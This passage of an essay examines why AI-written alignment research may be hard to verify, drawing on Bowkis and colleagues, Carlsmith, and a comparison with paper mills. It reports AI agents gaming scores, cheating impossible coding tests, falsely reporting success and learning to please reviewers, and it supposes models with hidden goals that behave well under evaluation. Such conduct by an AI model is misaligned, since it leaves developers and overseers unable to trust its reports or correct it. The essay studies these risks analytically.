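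Lean doesn't check whether a theorem matters, either. A program could produce endless trivial theorems, such as that 48,611 is not divisible by 7, and every one would pass. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns of a mill that would train one AI system to find questions mathematicians care about, have others try to answer them, use formal proofs to filter out mistakes, and sell authorship of the remaining papers. The papers would be correct and useful, and only the names on them would be false. Some of the experts he asked thought this plausible within a few years. OpenAI's release came five days after his letter, so producing such papers is no longer hypothetical. He points out that a detector of AI text would be useless because buyers can rewrite the paper. STOC's video rule might stop a few buyers.

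### Why alignment research is harder to check

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that AI safety research could go badly wrong even if no person or AI is trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a company whose current AI agents study whether its next model is safe. People and agents combine the studies into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues think this assessment could be convincing but wrong. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

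Their first premise is that the work involves many fuzzy tasks, where success has no clear criterion and experts may reasonably disagree. Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to find out whether it would, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People are often bad at this sort of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without evidence for it.

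Some of these tasks can become less fuzzy. Engineers who test safety-critical machines list the situations that matter and count how many they have covered, so they can partly measure whether they have tested enough. But the list contains only what somebody thought of, and testing everything on it doesn't show that each test measures the right thing. Nobody has a formal statement of "behaves as people intend" to compare the research with, whereas mathematicians agree on the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis even though it remains unproved.

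The second premise is that the errors left in AI research will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose a batch of studies contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. After one round of corrections, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. After another, about 1 obvious and 16 subtle errors remain. The research has improved a great deal, but a third review would find only about two of the 17 remaining errors, so a review that found none would be weak evidence that the research was free of errors.

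Human research also has to win reviewers' approval, but training makes the problem worse for AI. An agent that learns from reviewers' approval learns to produce whatever they approve, including a subtle error that makes a result look stronger. In a mild version of this, agents in Anthropic's April trial found new ways to game the score after the researchers had blocked others.

The third premise is that AI agents may make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers wouldn't think to look for that. But once someone has found such a mistake, reviewers can easily add it to a checklist, so the premise is strongest for mistakes that nobody has found yet and for arguments that people can't follow at all.

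The AI errors documented so far are mostly much cruder. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues cite these figures and accept that such behaviour is currently fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

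### Five studies with one flaw

The fourth premise is about combining studies, and it applies even if each study reports its uncertainty accurately. Suppose five studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that half of each study's risk of being wrong comes from one flaw that they would all share, such as an honesty test that doesn't measure honesty. The flaw has a 5% chance of existing, and if it does, all five studies are wrong. Each study is as reliable as before, but the chance that all five are wrong is 5,000 times higher. If they are all wrong, the model might still be safe, but nobody would have good evidence that it is.

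Adding more studies of the same sort doesn't lower the risk, which is still 5% with 50 of them. A single study that uses a different method and has an independent 10% chance of being wrong would reduce it to 0.5%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to share more flaws than human research, because agents often have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and habits. Kim and colleagues' study offers some indirect support, since AI reviewers repeated one another's points far more often than human reviewers did. Agreeing on criticisms isn't quite the same as sharing errors, but reviewers who notice the same things probably also overlook the same things.

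We can't tell from the studies alone how much of the risk they share, since five studies will agree with each other both when they are all right and when they all have the same flaw. People usually estimate the shared risk from earlier cases in which the truth came out. Before 2008, financial firms used data from years when American house prices had mostly risen to estimate how often mortgages would default together. Those estimates were reasonable for the years they were based on, but using them had disastrous results when prices fell.

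### No safe way to learn from mistakes

The last premise is that alignment research can't correct itself as other sciences do. Physicists abandoned the aether after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905, and the mistake had done little harm beyond wasting their time. A company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error, and may not get a chance to correct it afterward.

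The argument depends heavily on this premise, which is true of some failures but not others. If a released chatbot agrees too readily with its users, people notice and complain, and the company can use that feedback to retrain it. The premise does hold for the case Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious damage. Anyone who expects warning signs to appear first in weaker models will find the argument less alarming.

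Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the size of any of these effects, but they propose experiments that would. In one, some agents hide errors in a collection of papers and others try to find them. In another, agents work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the right answer is known.

### Trusting AI research less

One reply is that people already know AI research is unreliable and will discount it, just as they discount a salesman's claims, however many studies AI writes.

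Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. A good study would report "safe" for 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a report of "safe" should reduce the reader's estimate to about 3%. But if the reader thinks an AI-written study would report "safe" for 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, the same report only reduces the estimate to about 14%. The reader hasn't been fooled but hasn't learned much either, and somebody still has to decide whether to release a model with a 14% chance of being unsafe.

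Ten such weak studies would bring the estimate below 1% if their errors were independent, but if the studies share a flaw, the later ones add almost nothing. The reader therefore has to know how far the errors are shared to choose the right discount, and Bowkis and colleagues say people get that judgement wrong.

The reply is a good answer to the warning about false confidence, provided that people discount enough. But discounting gives up most of the benefit of automation, because a million AI-written studies might then persuade a careful reader no more than a few thousand human-written ones would. A blanket discount also reduces trust in sound studies as much as in bad ones. The only way to avoid this is to find out which studies deserve more trust.

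### Judging the work or whatever produced it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. An essay he wrote in 2025, one of the sources of the research plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, distinguishes between evaluating research by its output and by the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can check what it says, or ask who wrote it and how. Most people do some of both, and they rely more on the process when the output is hard to check.

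Researchers get evidence about a human colleague's process with almost no effort. They usually have good reason to think that the colleague is trying to get the right answer. With an AI agent, people have to gather this evidence deliberately, for example by studying how it behaves on tasks they can check or by examining what happens inside the model.

Carlsmith is optimistic partly because much alignment research resembles ordinary science. An experiment on whether a training method makes a model more honest, for example, produces results that others can repeat and predictions they can test, and people have a fairly good record of judging this kind of work in physics and biology. He worries more about conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall safety strategy, where people can only think and argue about a claim. People are much worse at judging claims this way, and often never agree.

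He also thinks the first goal is fairly modest, since building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people is easier than making a superintelligent system safe. Companies that want to automate biology or software research face similar evaluation problems, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. Agents that can reliably do experimental work could also run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, which would help people judge the conceptual research.

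One of those experiments would train an agent on easy problems and test whether it also does well on harder ones that people can still check. If it does, people have some reason to trust it on problems that are harder still. But an agent that has learned to do good research and one that has learned to please reviewers could score equally well on everything reviewers can check, and differ only on work they can't. An agent with hidden goals could also deliberately behave well in such experiments, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

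Criticism has a similar problem. A person can usually confirm an omission that an agent reports in a study, but has nothing specific to check if the agent reports that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that people can check much of the experimental work, and that combining the results into a safety assessment is partly a matter of judgement. Their disagreement is about this last step. Carlsmith doubts that it needs much new conceptual research, at least for the first automated alignment researchers, while Bowkis and colleagues think undetected errors would do the most damage there. Anthropic's trials can't settle this, because nobody had to combine the agents' results into a decision about whether to release a model. Until someone runs a test like the one with hidden errors, Bowkis and colleagues' more cautious view seems the better basis for such a decision,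 since a wrong decision could do far more harm than a delay.

### How far the comparison with paper mills holds

Alignment agents and paper mills can both produce studies much faster than people can check them, and both face selection for whatever passes review. A mill submits its papers widely, and the methods that get papers accepted survive, whether or not anyone at the mill understands why. Training on human approval selects an agent's methods in the same way, but faster. In both cases, a detector trained on past mistakes will be weak against new ones, as happens when journals train classifiers on old retractions.

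Shared templates are another similarity. Paper mills reuse images and wording across many papers, which is how investigators linked thousands of them. If a thousand AI-written studies share a flaw, discovering it once could likewise identify all of them. But investigators found the reused images because they were visible on the page, and a shared assumption about what an honesty test measures may not appear in any of the studies.

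The biggest difference between paper mills and AI research systems is intent. Whoever runs a mill generally knows that the experiment never took place, and many of the best checks look for signs of fabrication, such as an impossible mean or a cell line that doesn't exist. AI research systems usually do run something, and Shen and colleagues' audit found far more reports that didn't match the code than faked results. A company that copied the sleuths' methods would therefore be looking for the rarer fault. The difference would shrink if a model tried to deceive its developers, and such a model could probably produce far more consistent forgeries than a mill does.

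A developer can also see much more than a journal editor can. Editors have to ask authors for data and often get nothing, while a developer can record everything its agents do. It can also rerun the agent that wrote a paper, which no one has been able to do with a paper mill. It can have the same agent attempt a problem a hundred times, or work on a data set with a planted error, and count how often the agent gets the wrong answer. If the results are bad, the developer can retrain the agent, but training it against the errors that reviewers found may teach it to make errors that they don't find.

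There is a good case that comparing paper mills with AI-produced safety research is altogether misleading. Many mill papers do little harm if nobody reads them, whereas a safety assessment is written for someone to act on. Journals also deal with thousands of separate authors, most of them honest, so it makes sense to ask what share of flagged papers are bad. If one model writes nearly all the studies, they may well be right or wrong together, and an error rate per paper is a poor measure of that risk. Retraction at even Hindawi's fairly quick pace would also be far too slow for a company that has already released its model.

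The case for the comparison is that paper mills provide a long record of how institutions respond when papers become easy to produce, whereas the arguments about automated alignment research are mostly predictions. Publishers had financial reasons to keep accepting papers, and some acted only after outsiders had identified the fraudulent ones. An AI company that checks its own agents' safety research has a similar conflict of interest, because a favourable result lets it release a product. That conflict exists whether or not the errors are deliberate.

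How well the rest of the comparison with paper mills fits depends on who is checking. A developer has the model and its logs, and can measure error rates that no publisher could measure for a mill. A regulator or journal that receives only the finished paper has none of this, and is in much the same position as the editors who judged the mills' manuscripts.
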